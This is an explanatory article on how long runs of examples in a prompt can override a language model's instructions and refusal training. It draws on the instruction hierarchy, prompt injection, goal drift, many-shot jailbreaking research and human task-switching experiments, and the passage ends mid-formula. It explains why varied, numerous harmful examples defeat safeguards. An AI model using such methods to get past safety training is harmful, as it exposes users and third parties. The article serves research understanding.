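# How examples in a prompt can override a language model's instructions and safety training

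## What sets a language model's task: training, instructions and examples

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out jobs of many steps by calling other software. Whether a model translates a letter, summarises it or refuses the request depends on its training, the explicit instruction it receives, and any examples of earlier questions and answers in the text it is given. These usually agree. When they conflict, a long enough run of examples can override the instruction, and sometimes also the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

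A harmless case has the same structure. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to answer in Russian, but every earlier reply in the conversation is in French. A user then asks what time the museum opens. The instruction conflicts with the pattern of earlier replies, and it is not obvious which language the model will use, or how many French replies it takes before the model answers in French.

### Training and the weights

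A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next word on a very large body of text. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, cautions that models at this stage "are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Such a model may continue a question with more questions, as in a quiz.

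Further training, or fine-tuning, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first train the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal replies. People then compare alternative replies, and the developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the second model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. It curbs behaviour that pretraining made possible but does not necessarily remove the underlying ability.

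### Instructions, roles and a single stream of text

The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so everything particular to a conversation reaches it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies, and the context window is the most text it can process at once. Anthropic's largest models have context windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*. The window fills as a conversation goes on because each new turn includes all the previous ones in full, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. If the museum chatbot has replied in French fifty times, the prompt for its next reply includes all fifty.

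Each message has a role label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five: system (messages from OpenAI), developer (the customer who builds an application), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool (the output of other programs, such as a web search). The common term "system prompt" covers the first two. NIST, for instance, uses it for instructions from either the model's maker or the application's designer. In the running example, the line about Russian is in the system prompt, the question about the museum has the user label, and the French replies have the assistant label. If the chatbot looked up the museum's website, the text it retrieved would have the tool label.

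The labels matter because they determine how much authority each message has. Under what researchers call the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in documents or tool outputs. OpenAI's version adds that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal rank, and that assistant and tool messages have no authority. Under that version, the model also should not let lower-level content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The museum case is easy under these rules. The fifty replies have no authority, so the model should answer in Russian.

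OpenAI replaced that document on October 29, 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". A new subsection that bears on examples explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). French replies are therefore not commands, but they may be legitimate evidence of what people intend. Perhaps the users speak French and the developer forgot to update the instruction. A model has to use such evidence without letting it override the instruction, which is harder to train than simply obeying whoever ranks higher.

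The prompt also doesn't physically separate the levels of the hierarchy. System text, user text, old replies and web pages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the role labels that mark where each message begins are tokens too. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text from a web form as if it were a command. A model follows the hierarchy only to the extent that training has taught it to treat text after one marker differently from text after another, and that training is incomplete. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites tests in which such hierarchies proved unreliable and models responded more to appeals to authority and expertise than to formal priority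 markers. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

### Examples in the context

An example, or shot, is a question with its answer, or a user turn with the assistant's reply, placed in the prompt before the real request. Suppose a prompt contains three lines that each pair a country with its capital, then a fourth country alone. Most models will supply the fourth capital, even without an instruction to do so. This is called in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by the contents of its prompt, with no change to its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the conversation. Developers routinely rely on it because a few sample replies often convey a format or tone better than a paragraph of description.

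OpenAI lets developers submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model generated. The fifty French replies would therefore carry the same "assistant" label whether the model wrote them during the conversation or someone pasted them in. Researchers use this freedom to build controlled experiments, and attackers can use it too.

### Override and its forms

Override occurs when a model follows a pattern or command in its context instead of its instruction or its trained behaviour, as it would if it answered in French about the museum. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) summarises Camassa and Shiller (2026) as finding that repeated contrary examples can make models follow the pattern instead of an instruction, and that standard capability tests do not predict well which models are susceptible. A more capable model therefore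 won't necessarily keep following its instruction.

A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The examples make the model more likely to comply with the next such request, and the effect grows with their number. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. The many-shot kind is distinctive because it can work through the number of examples alone, without any command or argument. It became practical as context windows grew long enough to hold hundreds of exchanges.

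Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, that a model obeys as if it were an instruction. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for cases where users override an application's instructions directly. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the person using the system. A line on the museum's website telling all visitors' chatbots to reply in French would be a mild case. A single command may be enough for this kind of attack, without a pattern of examples.

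Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal, and it can happen without an attacker. An agent works in a loop: the model produces an output, the software acts on it, and the result goes back into the prompt for the next step. After some hours, the original instruction may be a few lines at the top of a very long record of the agent's own actions, and any early deviation in that record has become an example the model may follow. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, on which models followed instructions less closely as contexts grew longer and instructions more complex.

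These cases differ in what the context overrides. The instruction to answer in Russian is part of the context, where it competes with the French replies. A developer can repeat it, reword it or move it closer to the question, and an experimenter can delete it to see what the model does without it. A trained refusal is in the model's weights, so it is present in every conversation and intervening text cannot push it further away. Finding out what a model would do without its safety training requires a different model. NIST does not make this distinction, and counts both system prompts and safety training as technical restrictions that an attacker may try to circumvent. The two are not fully separate, since a model follows its system prompt only because it was trained to.

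NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model assigns any probability to an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will bring it out. So if safety training makes harmful replies rare but not impossible, the context can still make them more likely.

### Two measures and the log odds

The simplest way to measure override is to run many conversations and count the share of replies that follow the instruction. *Position, Role or Label* (2026) did this for conflicts between instructions, using 50 scenarios in which an agent calls tools or writes files. On gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models with publicly available weights, the models followed the operator's instruction, which came first, in 76 to 85 percent of cases when the conflicting lines stood alone. When the researchers put the same lines inside realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, that share fell to between 46 and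 70 percent. They suggest this may be partly because the operator's instruction had become a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt. A share measured with one prompt layout therefore does not transfer easily to another, even for the same model.

The share of replies in which the examples override the instructions is easy to obtain for any model, but it is a coarse measure. It also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If a model gives French a 40 percent chance and Russian 60, it will nearly always reply in Russian at the lowest temperature, and the count will show almost no override. At a temperature that samples directly from the probabilities, about four replies in ten will be in French.

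Researchers can instead measure the probability that the model gives to the unwanted reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it is tiny for long replies. Researchers usually compare short fixed replies or look only at the first token, where a Cyrillic or Latin letter often shows which language the reply is in. Companies do not always give access to these probabilities. NIST lists limiting such outputs as a possible defence, since attackers can also use them. Models with public weights are easier to study this way.

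Probabilities are awkward to compare near zero and near one, so researchers often convert them to log odds, which are the logarithm of one outcome's probability divided by the other's. Here, zero means French and Russian are equally likely, a positive number means French is more likely, and a negative number means Russian is. As a made-up example, suppose the odds of French against Russian start at 1 to 100 and each French reply in the context doubles them.

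| French replies added | Odds of French | Probability of French | Log odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | −4.61 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 7% | −2.53 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 39% | −0.45 |
| 7 | 1.28 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10.24 | 91% | 2.33 |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, while the log odds rise by the same 0.69 with every example. The log odds pass zero between the sixth and seventh examples. This is the crossover point, where the model becomes as likely to follow the examples as not. An experimenter who only counted French replies could easily miss the early rise and conclude that the instruction was secure, because at the starting odds a test of 20 replies would contain no French about four times in five.

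### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why the chatbot answers in French. The first is that examples are evidence of which task people want, and enough French replies outweigh one line about Russian. The second is that earlier replies leave the model in a persistent French-answering state that interferes with the instruction, regardless of what those replies suggest people want. The third is that the model retains the instruction and could repeat it correctly, but does not follow it. The fourth is that the model misidentifies the source of a text, and gives an old reply or a web page the authority of the developer or the user.

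## What experiments on people show about switching tasks and neglecting instructions

Psychologists have long studied how people follow one instruction after doing something else. In 1927 Arthur Jersild had people work through lists of numbers. On some lists they repeated one calculation, such as adding six to each number, and on others they alternated between adding six and subtracting three. People take longer on mixed lists like these, according to *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues. Later researchers have tried to find out what takes up the extra time. In related work, researchers study why people sometimes ignore an instruction that they understand and can repeat.

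Both lines of research use the idea of a task set, the mental settings that prepare a person for a particular task. For a simple task, they cover what to attend to and which response goes with each answer.

### A task-switching experiment

*Inattention and task switching performance* (Arabacı and Parris, 2019) shows how the method works. A digit from 1 to 9, but never 5, appears in one quarter of a square. In the top half, the participant judges whether the digit is odd or even, and in the bottom half, whether it is lower or higher than five. Both tasks use the same two keys, x for "even" or "lower" and n for "odd" or "higher". The digit moves clockwise, so the task changes on every second trial and the participant always knows which task is next. A short sequence might run as follows:

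| Trial | Position | Task | Digit | Correct key | Type of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | Odd or even | 8 | x | Start |
| 2 | Top right | Odd or even | 3 | n | Repeat |
| 3 | Bottom right | Lower or higher | 8 | n | Switch |
| 4 | Bottom left | Lower or higher | 3 | x | Repeat |
| 5 | Top left | Odd or even | 7 | n | Switch |

A switch trial has a different task from the trial before it, and a repeat trial has the same task. The switch cost is the average response time on switch trials minus the average on repeat trials, and researchers calculate a cost in errors the same way. If someone takes 700 milliseconds on repeat trials and 850 on switch trials, the cost is 150 milliseconds. *Task Switching* (Gilbert and Shallice, 2001) says that reported costs range from zero to several hundred milliseconds.

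This design fixes a problem with Jersild's lists. Someone working through a mixed list has to keep two rules in mind, which could slow them down even if changing tasks took no time. In the digit experiment, that burden is the same on switch and repeat trials. The burden does slow people down, since they take longer on repeat trials in a mixed block than on the same task in a block of its own. Psychologists call this difference the mixing cost and measure it separately.

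People also tend to be slower and less accurate on digits that require different keys in the two tasks. The correct key for an 8 is x in one task and n in the other, so a person who applies the wrong rule will press the wrong key. The correct key for a 7 is n in both, so the same mistake would go unnoticed. The difference in performance suggests that the rule people are supposed to ignore still has some influence.

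### Preparing for a switch

*Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), by Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell, introduced the design in which the task switches predictably. Participants saw pairs of characters, such as a letter beside a digit. One task was to judge whether the digit was odd or even, and the other was to judge whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The task changed on every second trial in five experiments and on every fourth trial in a sixth.

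Rogers and Monsell varied the time between one response and the next pair of characters. The switch cost fell as this interval grew to 0.6 seconds, so people could do part of the switching in advance. But a large cost, called the residual cost, remained even when they had 1.2 seconds. In the sixth experiment, it affected only the first of the four trials, so doing the new task once apparently removed the cost that preparation had left.

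Rogers and Monsell explained these results by reconfiguration, meaning that the mind needs time to change its settings before it can do a new task. People can make part of the change as soon as they know what is coming. The rest has to wait for the first stimulus of the new task, which explains both the residual cost and its disappearance after one trial. Other researchers, including Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), have proposed specific steps. Those three separated replacing the current goal, which people can do early, from loading the rules that link stimuli to responses, which they can do only when a stimulus appears.

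Rogers and Monsell had evidence that active preparation, and not just passive fading of the old settings, reduced the switch cost at longer intervals. The cost fell when the interval stayed constant throughout a block, but not when short and long intervals came in random order. Fading alone should have reduced it equally in both cases. Other experiments give people a cue before each trial and vary the time from cue to stimulus separately from the time since the last response. Kiesel and colleagues conclude from these that preparation has an effect of its own, although some fading probably occurs as well.

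De Jong (2000) suggested that the residual cost arises because people can prepare completely but often fail to do so. Switch trials would then be a mixture of fully prepared and wholly unprepared ones, and De Jong showed that the spread of response times fits such a mixture. Nieuwenhuis and Monsell (2002) offered people money and feedback for fast responses, but this barely raised the estimated share of prepared trials. If people are failing to prepare, lack of effort is probably not the main reason.

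Lien and colleagues (2005) found that people can also prepare for only part of a task. Their participants switched between judging colours and judging shapes, with three stimulus-response rules for each task and more than two seconds to get ready. Each person had one preferred rule per task, and switching tasks did not impair performance on that rule but greatly impaired it on the other two.

### Interference from the previous task

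In 1994, Alan Allport, Elizabeth Styles and Shulan Hsieh proposed instead that the old task set stays active after the task changes and competes with the new one. They called this task-set inertia. On this account, the switch cost is mainly the extra time people need to settle on a response while the two tasks compete, so it does not directly measure how long reconfiguration takes.

In a well-known experiment on task switching, participants switched between reading colour words and naming the ink colour, which didn't match the word (for example, "red" in blue ink). Adults read words faster than they name ink colours because they have had far more practice at reading. As Gilbert and Shallice describe the results, people read words more slowly just after naming a colour, but were not detectably slower at naming colours just after reading a word. Later experiments found that switching to colour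 naming also slowed people down, though less than switching to reading did.

This is surprising if the switch cost measures reconfiguration time, because an easy and familiar task should not take longer to set up than a hard one. Allport and colleagues attributed the longer delay to the previous task. To name the ink colour, a person has to suppress the habit of reading the word. That suppression continues for a while, so it interferes when the person switches back to reading. Reading a word requires little suppression of colour naming, so there is less to overcome when the person switches back to colour naming.

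Meuter and Allport (1999) found the same asymmetry when bilingual people named digits in their first or second language. Switching back to their first language slowed them more than switching to their second. The explanation is similar, in that speaking the weaker language requires a person to hold back the stronger one.

The asymmetry does not always occur. Yeung and Monsell (2003) reproduced it, then reversed it by making the word appear slightly later than the colour, which reduced the overlap between the two. It also reversed when the two tasks used different sets of responses. They concluded that switching to the stronger task reliably slows people more only when interference is greatest. They also showed that suppression is not needed to explain the asymmetry. In their model, doing a task leaves it slightly more active for a while. This boost makes more difference to a weak task, which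 starts from a lower level, so a weak task that someone has just done competes unusually strongly with the next one.

Rogers and Monsell also objected that if interference from the previous task causes the cost, the cost should fade over several trials, but in their experiments it disappeared after one. Later experiments have weakened this argument by showing that people often continue to speed up over several repetitions when tasks come in random order. Interference might also fade fast enough to have little effect on the second trial.

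Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, looked for that interference in the brain using a known electrical sign of memory. When people recollect something about a word they studied earlier, electrodes over the left rear of the scalp record a more positive voltage about 500 to 800 milliseconds after the word appears than they do for a new word.

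Participants first studied 12 words, each on the left or right of a screen. They then saw these words mixed with 12 new ones. For two trials in a row, they did a memory task, deciding whether the word was new or had appeared on the left or right. For the next two, they reported only whether the word was now at the top, middle or bottom of the screen, so whether they had studied it was irrelevant. A cue indicated the task 2.3 seconds before each word. They did ten rounds, with different words each time.

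On the first position trial after the memory task, studied words still produced a voltage 1.65 microvolts higher than new words. On the second, the difference was 0.85 microvolts, too small to distinguish statistically from zero with 32 participants. The words alone cannot explain the larger difference on the first trial, because the studied words on the second were just as familiar. People still seemed to be retrieving memories on the first trial, although they no longer needed to and had had over two seconds to prepare.

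People whose brain signal fell more sharply between the two trials also tended to have larger switch costs, with a correlation of 0.45. This fits the inertia account but does not prove that the leftover activity caused the delay. The measure is also unreliable, since it divides one small voltage by another that is often close to zero. But a brain-imaging experiment by Yeung and colleagues (2006) found a similar relationship. Participants switched between judging faces and judging words, which depend on different brain regions, and activity in the regions for the irrelevant task predicted the size of the switch cost.

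### Suppressing the task just left

Mayr and Keele (2000) found that people are slower to return to a task they left recently than to one they left longer ago. They had people switch among three tasks, A, B and C, and compared the last trial of the sequence A, B, A with the last trial of C, B, A. Both trials require a switch from B to A, but responses were slower in the first sequence. Leftover activity alone should have had the opposite effect, because activity from A should be stronger in that sequence and speed up the response. Mayr and Keele concluded that people suppress a task when they leave it, and that the suppression takes time to wear off. They called this backward inhibition.

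Jost, Hennecke and Koch (2017), in *Task Dominance Determines Backward Inhibition in Task Switching*, asked whether people suppress a strong task more than a weak one. The strong task was to report an object's location by pressing the left key if it was on the left and the right key if it was on the right. The weaker tasks were to judge the object's colour or shape. In the first experiment, returning to a task after one trial away slowed people by 29 milliseconds for location and by 20 and 26 for the other two. With 20 participants, these differences were too small to be reliable, and six people were no faster at judging location than colour. The researchers then replaced the colour task with a harder one, judging the direction of stripes. Across all three experiments combined, the slowdown was largest for the location task.

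This is stronger evidence for suppression than the asymmetry between reading and colour naming, because leftover activity alone predicts the opposite result. But people do not seem to suppress a task every time they leave it. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) had people carry out a fixed series of small tasks and sometimes interrupted them before the last one. If people had suppressed the task they were doing when interrupted, they should have been slow to resume it. In three experiments, they did better when the next step repeated that task than when it was a different one, which suggests that the interrupted task had stayed active.

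### Combining the two explanations

Reconfiguration and inertia are compatible explanations. Monsell and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that a person may need an active process to change tasks because the old task is still interfering. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) attributes poorer performance after a switch to both the time that reconfiguration takes and the activation and suppression left over from earlier trials. According to Schmitz and Krämer's *Task Switching* (2023), most theorists now favour some combination of the two. In the usual version, preparation happens mainly before the stimulus appears, and interference has most of its effect afterwards.

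It is harder to say how much each contributes. Gilbert and Shallice built a computer model to see how much interference alone could explain. The model has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours, with stronger connections in the reading pathway. Other units represent the two tasks, and each favours the pathway for its own task. These units keep some of their activity from one trial to the next, and a stimulus can reactivate a task it recently appeared with. On each trial, activity builds up until the evidence for one response passes a threshold, and the number of steps this takes represents the response time.

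The model reproduced a wide range of human results, including some that critics had thought interference could not explain. It did so without a separate reconfiguration stage that holds up everything else. This makes the residual cost weaker evidence for such a stage, but it does not show that people lack one. The model also needs a signal specifying the task, so it does not explain how a person turns an instruction into a task set.

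### Memories of earlier trials

How much people slow down when they switch tasks depends partly on the stimulus. Allport and Wylie (2000) had people alternate between naming colours and reading words, and used only some of the words in both tasks. When people switched to reading, they were slower on words that had recently appeared in the colour task, but there was no reliable difference on repeat trials. Seeing a word again seems to bring back the task it appeared in earlier.

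Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020), in *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects*, take this idea much further. They propose that people store a memory of every trial, including the stimulus, the decision and the key they pressed. A new stimulus automatically retrieves memories of similar trials, which make the person more likely to repeat the earlier response. The most recent memories have the most influence.

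In the sequence above, the participant presses x for the 8 on trial 1. When another 8 appears on trial 3, the memory of trial 1 favours x, but the task has changed and the correct key is now n. If the task had still been odd or even, the same memory would have helped. So memory tends to speed up repeat trials and slow down switch trials, even if changing tasks is not itself difficult.

Cues add to this bias. Many experiments use a single cue for each task, such as a blue frame for the odd-or-even task, so the cue can repeat only when the task does. People process a repeated cue faster. When researchers gave each task two cues, they found that a new cue slows people down even if the task stays the same. Some of the slowdown that earlier experiments attributed to switching tasks therefore came from reading a new cue.

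Schmidt and colleagues built a computer model of their theory that also treats instructions as memories. Before the first trial, the model stores records of the rules, such as which key goes with "odd", much as a person might rehearse them. It later retrieves these records by the same process it uses to retrieve actual trials, so an instruction can compete directly with a past response. The model reproduces the basic switch cost and several finer patterns, including the effects of repeating a cue, a digit or a key.

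Memory retrieval probably does not explain the whole switch cost. In *Feature Integration and Task Switching*, Schmidt and Liefooghe accounted for repeated stimuli and responses, which reduced the switch cost but did not eliminate it. Schmidt and colleagues accept that something else contributes.

Other experiments suggest that people do use task rules. Gade and Koch (2007) trained people with one set of cues and then swapped the cues' meanings. Performance got worse even for stimuli whose correct key was unaffected by the swap, whichever cue appeared. People who had only memorised the key for each combination of cue and stimulus should have had no trouble with these. Forrest, Monsell and McLaren, in *Is performance in task-cuing experiments mediated by task-set selection...*, compared people who used task rules with people who had memorised individual responses, and found that they behaved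 differently. According to Schmitz and Krämer, switch costs have appeared when people learned the rules, but not when they learned each response separately.

### Practised solutions

The experiments described so far measure delays of a fraction of a second, and participants usually still get the answer right. Abraham Luchins studied a more lasting effect in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Participants solved five problems in a row that all required this method.

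They then met problems with an easier solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while those who had not nearly always found the short one. Luchins also included a problem that the long method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Many of the practised participants failed to solve it, although the answer was 28 − 3.

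Psychologists call this a mental set, or *Einstellung*. As a warning, Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the problems with short solutions. More of them found the short solutions, but many still did not.

A mental set differs somewhat from task-set inertia, because the task never changed in Luchins's experiment and nobody told the participants to use a particular method. On the problems with two solutions, people may just have reasonably expected a method that had worked five times to work again, and using it took only a little extra arithmetic. The problem that the long method could not solve is better evidence that a mental set can keep people from seeing a solution, because people still overlooked a simple subtraction.

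### Goal neglect

Sometimes people understand a rule and can state it but do not act on it. John Duncan and colleagues called this goal neglect in a 1996 paper, *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*. Their participants watched pairs of characters appear side by side and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, they saw either a plus sign, which meant they should watch the right side, or a minus sign, which meant they should watch the left. Some people carried on as if the sign had not appeared, though they could explain afterwards what it meant. This was common among patients with frontal lobe damage, and it also occurred in healthy people who scored low on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

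Duncan and colleagues found in 2008 that neglect depended on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how much a person had to do at a given moment. People neglected a rule more often when the experimenter had described more rules alongside it, even when they knew the other rules would not apply in the coming block.

To explain this, Duncan and colleagues propose that people turn instructions into a mental programme that specifies what to do and when. All the instructions have to fit into this programme, including those not needed yet. When there is too much to fit, some rules fail to control behaviour, although the person can still remember them.

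In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) tested 88 people aged 19 to 65 on two tasks, each with five rules for how to respond to certain kinds of display. Before each task, the experimenters questioned participants about the rules and corrected them until they got every rule right. The participants then did 16 practice trials and 40 real ones, and answered questions about the rules again afterwards.

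The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. By this standard, people neglected 28 percent of the rules. In 65 percent of those cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end. So in about 18 percent of all cases, a person remembered a rule but mostly failed to follow it. The neglect rate ranged from 19 to 42 percent, depending on the rule.

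Some of these failures may have had other causes. People had only 2.3 seconds to respond to each display, so someone who tried to apply a rule but was too slow would also score badly. The threshold of a quarter was also arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. Ordinary forgetting, however, does not explain the overall pattern. Scores on the rules correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57, and the correlation stayed the same when the researchers left out every rule that a person could no longer describe. Standard memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated with fluid intelligence at between 0.35 and 0.45.

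Saying the task aloud seems to help people act on it. In an experiment by Goschke (2000), people alternated between judging letters and judging colours. Before each trial, one group named the next task by saying "letter" or "colour", while another said an unrelated word, "Monday" or "Tuesday". The second group was slower, and the task they were not doing interfered more with their responses. Goschke proposed that people normally name the task to themselves and that saying something else prevents this.

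An instruction may also have less effect over time. Altmann and Gray (2008) had people do long runs of a single task, with a cue at the start of each run. People became slower and less accurate as the run went on, until the next cue. Kiesel and colleagues note that other experiments with runs of four or eight trials found no such decline, so the effect may depend on the experiment's design.

The trials people see during the run also matter. Kane and Engle (2003) used the task of naming a word's ink colour. People are told to ignore the word itself, but some trials don't test whether they do. If the word "red" is printed in red, a person who reads it still gives the right answer. Kane and Engle varied how often the word matched its ink colour and compared people with high and low working-memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else.

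When most words matched their colours, people with low capacity made more errors than the others on the rare words that did not match. They had apparently started reading the words instead of naming the colours, because reading had given correct answers for many trials. When few or no words matched, almost every trial required them to ignore the word. People with low capacity made about as many errors as the others in this condition, although conflicting words slowed them down more.

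Kane and Engle concluded that the task involves two abilities, keeping the goal active and resolving the conflict between word and colour. Trials that require the instruction help people keep it in mind, and this benefit can last. When a block of mostly matching words followed a block of mostly conflicting ones, people with low capacity were again slower on the conflicting words, but they no longer made more errors than the others.

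## First view: examples are evidence about which task is wanted

The people who slipped into reading words in Kane and Engle's experiment had some reason to do so, since reading had given the right answer on most trials. The first explanation of override is that a language model similarly has some reason to follow the examples. A prompt rarely specifies completely what people want, so the model has to infer it from the text, including the examples. If the museum chatbot has fifty French replies in its context and one line about Russian, French may be the better guess.

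On this view, pretraining leaves the model with a large stock of possible tasks and personas, and training as a whole sets how probable each one is before a conversation starts. Each example then makes some of them more probable and others less. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the size of the change. To compare two possibilities, multiply their odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is under one than under the other. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

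log odds after the examples = log odds before + the sum of each example's log likelihood ratio

If a French reply is twice as likely when people want French as when they want Russian, each French reply adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds that they want French rather than Russian. The invented figures for the museum chatbot followed this pattern.

### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model trained only to predict the next word behaves this way because of how ordinary documents are structured. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document the text belongs to. Xie and colleagues call this hidden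 property the concept.

Suppose a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". A biography would not normally jump between people like this, but each example still goes from a name to a nationality, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The model has used the two examples to pick out a task it could already do, rather than to learn a new one.

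In Xie and colleagues' mathematical account, the model's prediction is an average of the predictions it would make under every concept, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. They proved that the weight shifts to the correct concept as examples accumulate. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the correct one changes by a factor of e^(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially. That happens when the information in each example outweighs the confusion from joining unrelated examples. Joining them causes confusion because no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

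The proof assumes that the pretraining text comes from a mixture of simple random processes and that the model has learned their probabilities perfectly. Neither is true of real text and real models. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Accuracy improved with more and longer examples. It also varied with their order, which became important in later tests of the theory.

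### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that examples in a prompt override trained refusals in a regular pattern. They tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Their prompts contained up to 256 examples of an assistant behaving in ways the model's developers did not want. In some examples, the assistant answered dangerous requests. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions as a person with a trait such as psychopathy might, or replied to ordinary questions with insults.

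Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful replies to dangerous requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to work on all five models.

As well as counting harmful replies, Anil and colleagues measured their probability. Averaged over many questions, it followed this formula:

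−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

The quantity on the left is large when the harmful reply is very improbable and zero when it is certain. Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches. Researchers call this a power law. If K is zero and α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of examples halves the quantity on the left.

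The same kind of curve appeared on six sets of harmless questions covering logic, trivia and common sense. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from the examples and so to need fewer. These results are the main reason to take the evidence view seriously as an explanation of jailbreaks. They suggest that the learning from examples that makes models useful may be enough for a many-shot jailbreak to work, without any special flaw in safety training. Anil and colleagues drew the same conclusion cautiously, describing the similar curves as some evidence of a related mechanism.

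The variety of the examples mattered too. When every example involved discrimination, the prompt failed to elicit harmful replies to requests involving deception. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. We would expect this if the model were weighing hypotheses. Examples of one kind fit both an assistant that complies only with that kind of request and one that complies with anything, while varied examples are evidence against the narrower hypothesis. Changing the role labels in the prompt shifted the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope, as if the labels affected the starting odds but not the strength of the evidence from each example.

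But plain copying could produce a similar power law without any estimate of the task, so the curve does not prove that a model infers what people want. Anil and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of induction heads, which are components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Two different mechanisms of this type produced power laws too.

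### A formula for the crossover point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidence view into a formula that predicts when the examples will determine the model's behavior. The formula compares the possibility that the model should act out a particular persona with the possibility that it should not. The log odds of the persona with no examples in the prompt are b, which is negative for a persona that training has suppressed.

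To weigh the examples, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis's log likelihood falls by a fixed amount for every answer that does not fit it. If all N examples fit the persona and none fit the alternative, the evidence for the persona over the alternative should grow in proportion to N.

In practice the evidence grows more slowly, so Bigelow and colleagues add a discount based on the power law. Suppose the negative log probability of the nth example exceeds its final level by A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The sum of this excess over N examples is roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). They divide that sum by N to get the discount, then multiply the discount by the N units of evidence, which gives γ·N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). If α were zero, there would be no discount, and every example would add the same amount.

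The formula has one more term, for a direct push on the model's internal activity. Researchers call this activation steering. They record the activity that two contrasting sets of texts produce, take the difference between the averages, and add some multiple of that difference, m, while the model runs. If the model represents the persona as a single direction in its activity, the push should change the log odds by an amount proportional to its strength, or a·m. The complete formula is:

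log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

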